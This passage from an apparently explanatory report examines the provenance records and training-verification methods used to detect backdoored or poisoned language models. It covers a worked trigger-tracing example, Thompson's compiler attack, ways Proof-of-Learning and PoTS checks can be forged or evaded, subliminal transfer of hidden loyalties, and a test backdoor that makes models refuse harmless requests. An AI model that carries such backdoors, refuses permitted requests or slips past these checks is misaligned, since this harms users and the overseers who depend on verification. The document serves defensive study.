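| Hyperparameters | Settings of the learning algorithm, such as batch size, and the random seeds | Whether the random numbers came from the declared seed |
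| Hardware | Type of processor, and driver and tool versions | Whether the run used the expected kind of machine |
| Run records | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs, and digests of the output files | Whether the released file came from this run |

The claims go into an attestation, a signed statement about how a developer produced a particular file. Tan and colleagues use in-toto, an open format for such statements, and sign them through Sigstore. The signature covers both the claims and the model's digest, which is also in the attestation. If an attacker puts a clean model's attestation next to a tampered model, the digest doesn't match, and rewriting the digest makes the signature invalid.

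Some details, such as the random seeds, appear only as digests. This protects trade secrets, but an investigator has to get the original values from the developer and check that they match the digests. The list also has no separate entry for the checkpoint that fine-tuning starts from. That checkpoint is probably the most important link in a fine-tuned model's history, so the developer should record its digest too.

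### A gate that checks the claims

Tan and colleagues describe a gate that checks a model before it enters a company's training or production systems. The gate refuses file formats that can run code when loaded, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans for malware. It can also use results from a trial run in an isolated environment. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and saves the reasons.

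In the paper's worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint and tokenizer from a public hub. The files have no signer's identity, and their format allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines them and lists what the supplier must fix. If a trial load then starts unexpected programs or contacts outside addresses, the gate blocks the model. Missing claims alone lead to quarantine rather than a block, because Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed records are widely available.

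Tan and colleagues report no test of the gate, only a plan for one. The test would cover compromised software packages, malicious files from hubs and backdoored checkpoints, and measure delays and false alarms. Its measure of success looks too generous for backdoors. A step in an attack counts as covered if any of the gate's rules responds to it, and the backdoored checkpoints in the plan have incomplete records. The gate could therefore score well by quarantining them for their incomplete records alone. A backdoored model with complete, signed claims and no malware would probably pass, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scans can't fully detect subtle backdoors.

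### Formats from ordinary software and media

SLSA, a framework from the Linux Foundation, defines levels of assurance for records of how software was built. At the higher levels, the build service signs the record, which makes it harder for an individual developer to forge. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and versions for AI add models and datasets. Tan and colleagues use one for claims about a finished model, such as whether it contains custom code. C2PA, a standard for recording the origin and edits of images and other media, also has guidance for listing training datasets as a model's ingredients.

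Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that SLSA and in-toto fit AI training badly because both assume that a file has one parent and that the same inputs always give the same output. But a merged model can have many parents, and two training runs with the same inputs usually give different weights. Processors may add numbers in a different order in each run, and the resulting rounding differences build up over millions of steps.

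### Tracing a trigger through the checkpoints

Suppose the railway company started from a downloaded base model and trained it first on company documents, then on 60,000 questions and answers, and finally on examples of a polite tone, saving and signing a checkpoint after each stage. Months after release, a monitor flags the reply "The heron has landed", sent to a passenger whose logged message contained "marzipan-forty".

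The investigators now know the trigger, so they no longer have to search for it. They verify the signatures on the saved checkpoints, to make sure that nobody has replaced them, and send each checkpoint 300 timetable questions that contain the trigger. The results might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Replies with the payload, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0 |
| After company documents | 0 |
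| After questions and answers | 297 |
| After tone training | 295 |

By the 3/*N* rule, the payload rate in the first two checkpoints is probably below 1%, so the backdoor seems to have entered with the questions and answers. If the company also saved 64 checkpoints during that stage, the investigators can find the first affected one in six tests by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. The model needed repeated examples to learn the backdoor, so the investigators search all the data from the start of the stage up to that checkpoint.

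The company finds "marzipan-forty" in 250 examples, all from one file that a contractor supplied. The file still matches its recorded digest, so it was already poisoned when training began. The company can now review everything else this contractor supplied, including examples that may contain triggers nobody has discovered.

The company also needs to know which models to withdraw. It searches the records for every model descended from an affected checkpoint and finds the passenger app's model, a smaller copy for station kiosks, and a version that a coach operator fine-tuned. An internal search tool based on the first-stage checkpoint can stay in use.

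If the data search finds nothing, the digests may still help. The checkpoint that went into tone training should have the same digest as the one that came out of the previous stage. A mismatch would mean that someone changed the file between stages, for example by editing the weights directly.

### Why the search can point to the wrong stage

A backdoor may enter a model before it has any visible effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the payload rarely appeared before fine-tuning on clean data. Investigators who tested the checkpoints one by one might have blamed the clean data. To reduce this risk, they could fine-tune a copy of each earlier checkpoint on data they trust, then test the copies.

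The text search works in this example because the trigger is an unusual phrase. Finding the training examples behind a known harmful behaviour is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne list it as an open problem. They cite Phantom Transfer, a technique that produces poisoned data that can evade even a defender who knows exactly what the attack targets. With such data, investigators might identify the right stage but still not find the responsible examples.

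Saving enough checkpoints also costs money. Banerjee and Aarne discuss recording some or all of the weights, data and settings at every training step, but expect this to create major storage problems. A model with a 100-gigabyte checkpoint and 100,000 steps would need 10 petabytes for the weights alone. Saving every thousandth step would take 10 terabytes, and searching those 100 checkpoints would take at most seven tests. A developer could also store a digest of every step in a few megabytes. This would help detect later changes to the saved files, but nobody can test a digest for a trigger.

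### One unrecorded link

Suppose the contractor had done the second stage on its own computers and returned only the weights. The railway company could still tell that the backdoor came with the contractor's work, because it has checkpoints from before and after. But without the training data to search, it couldn't tell whether a poisoned file, an altered script or one of the contractor's employees was responsible, or look for other triggers from the same source. The safest course would be to discard the contractor's work and train again from the earlier checkpoint.

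A gap in the record of what was built from the model can leave the withdrawal incomplete. If the coach operator never recorded which model it had fine-tuned, the railway company may not know the copy exists, and the coach operator's passengers will keep using it.

Something like this happened with LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion image-text pairs that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it and recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus write that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list all of those models.

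Developers also have reasons not to publish such connections. Their data licences may forbid it, the training method may be a trade secret, and disclosure may expose them to lawsuits. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed claims that reveal only particular properties. For example, a developer might attest, without revealing a model's data, that the model doesn't descend from a certain checkpoint.

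### What a record of a web crawl leaves out

A complete record of a web crawl shows which documents the developer used, but not which were malicious. The record helps when an attacker buys expired domains from a dataset's list of web addresses and changes what they serve. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, estimates that buying enough control over a dataset often costs about $1,000, and sometimes only $60. It recommends that whoever compiles the list attach a digest of each item's original content, so that later users can discard anything that has changed.

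This doesn't help if the page was malicious from the start. A general crawl has no compiler who examined an original version, so there is no trusted content to compare with. The NSA guidance suggests accepting a claim only if it appears on many different sites. That rule would stop an attacker with one poisoned page, but a network such as Pravda could easily satisfy it by repeating a claim across many sites. It would also exclude much accurate text that appears in only one place.

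Filtering has a similar problem of scale. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to place about 250,000 poisoned documents, or roughly 0.0003% of the training text, for 250 to get through. This assumes the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. An attacker who can test text against the filter beforehand would need far fewer.

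### False records and true records of a compromised system

A dishonest developer can sign false claims. Snoogle, the fictional supplier of the backdoored loan model, could sign a statement that it used the bank's data and a standard script, then train on something else. The bank could verify the signature without learning that the claim was false. If the truth came out later, the signed statement would at least be evidence against Snoogle.

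The developer may also be honest but mistaken. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and uses it to produce a backdoored checkpoint. The cluster signs the record as usual, so the checkpoint has a valid chain of attestations. With ordinary software, an independent party could repeat the build and see that the digest differs. Repeating a training run would almost certainly produce a different digest even if nobody had tampered with the original.

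Some steps, such as preparing the data or converting the finished weights to another format, give the same result each time. Cesarano and Monperrus propose repeating those steps to check them, so that a user has to rely on the developer's word only for the training itself. Proving that the training took place as recorded is much harder.

An insider can also add poisoned data without recording it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) therefore recommends that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data. Forethought expects that auditing the finished model will ultimately not be enough without these records. This fits Lamerton and Roger's experiment, in which a monitor that read the training data found poisoned conversations that black-box audits missed. Forethought presents its conclusions as rough. It also suspects that the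 leading companies don't yet reliably prevent someone from swapping out a deployed model, which would be easier than poisoning the data.

### Thompson's compiler

Even an honest and complete record depends on the tools that produced the model. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained the problem for ordinary software in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns human-readable source code into a program that a computer can run, and the compiler itself comes from source code that an earlier compiler has translated. Thompson described an attack in three steps:

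1. He changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change.
2. He adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes into that version.
3. He compiles this source code once, installs the result, and removes both changes from the source code.

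The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password to the login program and passes both changes on to every new compiler it builds. A record of the build would be accurate, but it would identify the compiler by its digest, which doesn't show whether the compiler has been tampered with.

AI developers rely on a large amount of software written by other people. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a typical collection of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems. These projects depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages, and the whole collection contains about 392 million lines of code. A record of the software environment can list the packages. The list doesn't show which package is bad, but after someone discovers a bad one, it helps a developer find the affected models.

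### Models that write training data for other models

Developers also use models to write training examples, filter documents and rate answers for new models. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the data it writes, so they recommend recording which model generated each example. A developer that trains on generated text should treat the generating model's history as part of the new model's history.

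Reading model-generated training data may not reveal a problem with it. In an effect called subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that text. Banerjee and Aarne report that this works only if both models come from the same base model, which is common when a developer uses its own model to produce data for the next version. Generating the data with a model that has a different base would remove this route, although that model could still write openly poisoned examples. Forethought suggests extra caution with data generated partway through training, because an attacker with access to the unfinished weights could design harmless-looking examples for that particular model.

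David Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a test for Thompson's attack on compilers. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the builds are repeatable, the final result matches it byte for byte. No such comparison works for a trained model, because even two untampered training runs would give different weights.

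### How complete are records on public hubs?

The evidence on this is thin and fairly old. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of Hugging Face that reported that provenance information was widely incomplete and that publishers rarely signed it. They give no percentages, and the study predates the standard format for signing models.

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's base model and datasets in text fields on the model's page. A publisher can leave these fields blank or enter the wrong model, and even a correct entry may not identify the exact version. Searching these entries can help an investigator find possible descendants of a backdoored model, but it may miss some.

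### What the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends

Banerjee and Aarne's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, has four recommendations for the US government:

- Organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and specialist firms try to poison their models.
- Have the standards institute NIST write voluntary security standards for AI developers.
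- Set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about attacks.
- Fund research on detecting compromised models, securing training systems and limiting the harm that an untrusted model can do.

The proposed standards would cover data provenance, fingerprints of model versions and multi-person approval of important changes. They would have three levels of protection, from one against criminal groups with budgets of up to $1 million to one against state operations that may spend close to $1 billion. Developers would join the attack exercises voluntarily at first, but participation could become mandatory by the third year for those with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of these measures slow down work, and that companies may not adopt them unless researchers make them easier to use.

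### Official guidance and law

The NSA's May 2025 guidance asks organisations to keep a signed database of their training data to which they can only add entries. Whoever changes an item signs the new version. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. The guidance also advises organisations to ask dataset and model suppliers for a formal certificate that their products contain no known compromised data. This certificate offers limited assurance, because a supplier that has not discovered the poisoned data in its product can honestly sign it.

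Its advice to outnumber the poisoned examples by adding more clean data now looks wrong for backdoors, because Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data made little difference.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued supply-chain guidance with agencies from seven other countries and updated it in March 2026. It tells organisations to require a bill of materials for AI systems and keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved. It also warns that a digest or signature can't reveal changes made to data before publication. Its advice on reproducible builds, in which users assemble a model from its components and compare checksums, is hard to apply to the training step for the reasons Cesarano and Monperrus give.

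In May 2026, G7 cybersecurity agencies (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects these elements to change as AI develops. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), they are voluntary but could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

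Since August 2025, the AI Act has legally required developers of general-purpose models to keep records of the type and origin of their training data, and to publish a summary of the content they used. Developers of many open-source models don't have to keep these records, but they must still publish the summary. The Act doesn't require developers to sign the records or the summary, or to tie either to a model's digest. For text scraped from the web, the European Commission's template for the summary asks most developers to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, so an obscure site hosting an attacker's 250 documents would probably not appear.

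The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to take measures against data and model poisoning where appropriate. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

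## Can an outsider verify that the recorded training took place?

A signature on a training record identifies who made the claims, but the claims can still be false. To check them, an outsider can repeat the training, test the checkpoints the developer saved during it, rely on hardware that reports which program it ran, or ask for a cryptographic proof of the computation.

| Method | What the outsider does | Cost | Whom or what the outsider has to trust |
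|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the training | Repeats some or all steps and compares the weights | Up to that of the original run, which exact methods also slow down | Nobody, if the outsider does the work |
| Testing saved checkpoints | Looks for signs that the declared data produced each checkpoint, and repeats selected parts | From about 1% of the training to a third or more | The assumptions behind the tests |
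| Attested hardware | Checks a statement that the processor has signed | Low for answering queries, less clear for training | The chip maker |
| Cryptographic proof | Checks a short proof | Little for the outsider, a great deal for the developer | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound |

Most customers would have to trust an auditor to do the first two jobs. The auditor usually needs to see the data, code and weights, which many developers keep secret.

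### Why honest reruns give different weights

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last digits. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and different types of GPU split it differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same calculation comes out as 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Chips also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different platforms, because each platform has its own generator.

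In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights, but runs on three different types diverged steadily as rounding differences built up.

A checker who compares weights from different machines therefore needs a tolerance, and one wide enough for honest developers to pass also lets a dishonest developer hide changes within it. For example, suppose two honest copies of a model with a billion weights differ by about 0.00001 in each weight. The usual measure of distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is then about 0.32. A tampered copy that differs in only 10,000 weights can be just as close even if each of those weights is off by 0.003, about 300 times the per-weight difference between the honest copies. Comparing the weights one by one would expose this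 change, but not a smaller one spread across the whole model.

### Exact reruns

Srivastava and her co-authors removed the need for a tolerance on small models. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final weights need, then rounds after each operation. This usually removes the differences between GPUs, but occasionally two GPUs get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the auditor copies those decisions. The method gave identical weights on all three types of GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

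If the auditor gets different weights, the two sides compare digests of their checkpoints, using binary search to find the first step where they differ. With a digest for each of 85,000 steps, this takes at most 17 comparisons, and a judge has to repeat only that one step to see who is right. A dishonest trainer could falsify the rounding log to try to produce a model of its choice. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the few rounding decisions the auditor copies from the log leave too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

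In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on about 400 billion tokens of text. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that their software adds numbers in the same order and applies the same rounding rules on every machine. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, and it keeps the training text in the same order however many GPUs share the work. An auditor with an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor can therefore repeat a training step from the original cluster and should get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published the data, the code, the weights at every hundredth step and a digest for every step.

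Exactness made training take about five times as long as it did with ordinary optimised software, using the same design and the same 48 GPUs. Computing the digests added another six seconds per step, which raised the ratio to about 6.7. To limit the slowdown, the team used 8-bit arithmetic for much of the calculation, and the model ended with a somewhat higher loss than a 16-bit version.

Auditing the whole run also takes a lot of computation. The run had roughly 85,000 steps. Based on the speed of a single eight-GPU machine, one H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes per step, or 2.4 years in total. Donaghy and colleagues propose splitting the work among many independent auditors. Since the published weights are 100 steps apart, 850 auditors, each with one H100, could check one 100-step stretch apiece and finish in about 25 hours.

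A partial audit is much more likely to catch poisoned documents scattered through a training run than a single direct edit to the weights. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. If a developer secretly scattered that many across 250 random steps, an auditor who repeated nine random stretches, about 1% of the run, would have roughly a 93% chance of hitting at least one affected stretch, where even one undisclosed document changes the digest. If the developer edited the weights directly at a single point, the same audit would have about a 1% chance of finding the edit.

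If all the auditors used Gensyn's library of arithmetic operations, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary, they would all reproduce any tampering in the library itself, as with Thompson's compiler. Because the arithmetic is exact, someone could check for such tampering by independently writing a second library and testing whether it gives the same bits, which would be a version of Wheeler's test for compilers.

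Other teams are making reinforcement learning reproducible, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). This kind of training is harder to repeat because the model learns from answers it generates during the run, which must also be identical. Fixing the order of operations at first made models generate answers about 61.5% more slowly, and a later version lowered the slowdown to about 34%.

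### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

An earlier paper, *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), proposed that developers save checkpoints regularly and record which data they used between them. The checker repeats some stretches of training and accepts each one if the result is close enough to the saved checkpoint. To save time, the checker can repeat only the stretches with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged record contains unusually big jumps. The method was meant for resolving disputes over who owns a model and for checking outsourced work. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as honest training.

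Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the earlier attacks depended on loose settings. They then presented stronger attacks that worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computation. A forger who knows that the checker looks only at the largest changes can control which parts of the record get checked. Fang and colleagues also found no safe way to set the tolerance, because nobody had a precise model of how much honest runs differ from one another.

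Even without these attacks, the method would have suited backdoors poorly. A developer who plants a backdoor has usually done the training and wants to hide the data rather than save computation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes forged logs that replace some training examples with others while keeping the weight updates almost identical. Such a log could pass a check that tolerates small differences and still list the wrong data.

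### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set out to verify the data itself. Their method relies on a model briefly doing better on text it has just been trained on. The checker takes a sample from each stretch of the declared data and, at nearby checkpoints, compares the model's loss on it with the loss on text that the developer kept out of training. If the record is true, the model's advantage on the sample over the held-out text is normally greatest at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch.

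Tests for memorization of the declared training data exposed several kinds of false record for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. In one, the developer had joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, so the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. In another, the developer had skipped part of the declared text. With a 1% sample of the training data, the tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The same memorization effect appeared in models of up to a billion parameters.

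The tests can't detect extra data, because the checker can't measure the loss on text it doesn't have. Instead, the checker has to look for unusually large weight changes and rerun the suspicious stretches of training. This worked when the team added 5% computer code to one stretch. But Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up less than 0.1% of one stretch of this GPT-2 run, even if an attacker put them all into it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors inserted through small additions to the data or small edits to the weights.

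### Proof-of-Training-Steps

A method from October 2025 does target backdoors. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, short for Proof-of-Training-Steps, propose checking a run while it is under way instead of afterwards. The trainer and auditor start from the same checkpoint, and the check works as follows:

1. The trainer performs one step and gives the auditor the new weights, along with the batch of data and settings that supposedly produced them.
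2. The auditor performs the same step but updates only the last layer, or the last few, and leaves the earlier layers as they were.
3. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those last layers. If it is above a threshold taken from honest runs, the auditor rejects the step.

This saves time because training calculates its corrections backwards from the model's output, so the auditor can stop that calculation after a few layers. The auditor still has to run the whole model forwards.

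The team fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. In some runs, the trainer declared clean data but used batches in which 10% to 75% of the examples contained a trigger. One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests. The table shows how often each model refused after one poisoned step.

| Model | 10% poisoned, with trigger | 10% poisoned, without trigger | 25% poisoned, with trigger | 25% poisoned, without trigger |
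|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56.4% | 7.7% | 88.1% | 32.0% |
| Falcon3-1B | 42.7% | 11.3% | 69.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.7% | 5.6% | 69.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.5% | 8.7% | 84.1% | 46.4% |

Checking only the last layer revealed a clear difference at 10% for every model except Llama, which showed one only at 50%. Checking a few more layers improved detection for Llama. The method also detected one to three extra poisoned steps that the trainer secretly performed before reporting.

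The smallest poisoned share in the tests was 10% of the training data, although the paper's summary describes protection with triggers in "up to 10%" of it. Smaller shares should be harder to catch because they change the weights less. A batch held 16,384 tokens, or about 128 examples of the maximum length, so 10% is about 13 examples. An attacker who spreads 250 documents through a long run may put just one into a much larger batch. The backdoors in the test were also fairly conspicuous. Clean models refused at most 2.4% of harmless requests without the trigger, so an ordinary output check would probably have flagged most of the poisoned ones.

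Seddik and colleagues write that verification is "sometimes" three times as fast as training, and give Falcon3-1B as the example. Even at that speed, checking every step adds a third to the computation. The auditor can check random steps instead, but may then miss the poisoned ones. Running several steps before each comparison didn't work well, because the frozen early layers made the auditor's version drift from the trainer's.

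The experiments didn't test direct edits to early layers. The auditor compares only the last layers but accepts the whole new checkpoint, so such an edit would apparently pass and become part of the next starting point. The method also assumes that both sides have identical hardware, and nobody has yet shown that it works for pre-training, reinforcement learning or large models.

### Attested hardware

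A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware computes the program's digest and signs it with a key stored in the chip. An outsider who verifies the signature learns that a genuine chip ran that exact program. If the program also records the digests of its training data and finished weights, the signed statement links the program, data and weights. Nobody has to repeat the training, so rounding differences don't matter and the data can stay secret.

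For years, this protection was available mainly on ordinary processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a workaround. The protected processor keeps the model and the random numbers, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected GPU, and recomputes a random sample of the results to catch cheating. The method was designed for training with privacy guarantees and, like any spot check, it can miss rare cheating.

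Newer NVIDIA GPUs have a protected mode of their own. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), B200 GPUs answered queries about 1% to 3% more slowly in this mode, but the slowdown was 30% to 40% when the software was badly configured. The low figure doesn't apply to training, because part of the slowdown grows with the encrypted traffic between GPUs, and the GPUs in a large training run exchange a lot of data at every step.

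Software for such statements has also improved. PAL*M (2026) is a framework for attesting how a developer trained a large language model, including when the training program randomly samples a dataset too big for protected memory.

An outsider who relies on these statements has to trust the chip maker and the security of its chips. Srivastava and colleagues warn that customers lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, because the attacker can then sign false statements. Someone also has to read the program that the digest identifies, since the hardware will attest a program even if it adds poisoned data.

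### Cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof, the outsider doesn't have to trust the hardware or an auditor. The developer expresses the training as a very long list of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly. A zero-knowledge version reveals nothing about the data or weights beyond the claim itself.

The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to make. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image model on 16 images. Their own method, which relies on an auditor, took six seconds for a comparable step. At 22 minutes a step, proving a run with as many steps as Gensyn's would take about three and a half years, even for that small model. Newer proof systems may well be faster, but a language model with billions of parameters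 needs far more computation at each step. Some systems also replace parts of the network with simpler functions that are easier to prove, which can make the model less accurate.

### Who chose the random numbers?

A rerun can match the record exactly and still miss a backdoor hidden in the random numbers used in training, as in the work of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Bogdanov and colleagues. If the record lists those numbers, the auditor uses the same ones and gets the same backdoored weights. Inspecting the numbers wouldn't reliably expose the backdoor, so the trainer has to show where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this.

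The verifier can supply the random numbers. This works well for a bank that orders a model for its own use, because the bank has no reason to plant a backdoor in it. It works less well for a public model with many users, because whoever supplies the numbers, rather than the trainer, could plant the backdoor.

The developer can also prove that it generated the random numbers fairly. Choi and colleagues' scheme, designed to stop forged records, could serve this purpose. The developer hashes all the training documents together with a 32-bit number of its choice, and uses the result as the seed for a public random number generator. An auditor can repeat this calculation. The developer can still try different seeds by changing its number or a comma in one document, but this helps very little. If each of 100 random vectors has a 1-in-50 chance of fitting a secret chosen in advance, all of them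 fit about once in 10¹⁷⁰ attempts. The assurance is weaker if the developer announces a seed without a rule for choosing it, though a fixed public generator still makes such a coincidence extremely unlikely.

The third option is for several independent servers to generate the numbers together. Suppose three servers each secretly pick a number from 0 to 99. Each first publishes a digest of its number combined with a long random string, so that it can't change its choice later and the others can't guess it. They then reveal 17, 62 and 45, add them to get 124, and keep the last two digits, 24. If at least one server picked at random, the result is random whatever the others chose. A server's operator could withhold its number to block an unwanted result, so the protocol also needs a rule for that case.

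All three remedies must be combined with a check of the training itself. More seriously, Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that verification works only if the customer and the provider have agreed on a training procedure. A customer who relies on the provider's expertise to choose the data, design and training method has no independent procedure to compare with the record.

### Faithful training on poisoned data

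Even a perfect proof that the recorded training took place would not expose the contractor's file with 250 examples of "marzipan-forty" as malicious. If the railway company declared the file and trained on it, the record is true. An exact rerun gives the same weights, attested hardware reports the right program and data, and a cryptographic proof is valid. All three checks confirm that the company followed the recorded procedure, but that procedure produces a backdoored model.

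Donaghy and colleagues accept this limit, saying that an audit of their model can expose undisclosed data but doesn't remove biases from the declared data. They published all the training text, so anyone can search it for poison, but it runs to 400 billion tokens. That would make about 240 million documents if they were as long, on average, as Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. A monitor with the false-alarm rate of Lamerton and Roger's data check would flag nearly five million harmless documents, along with perhaps 250 poisoned ones.
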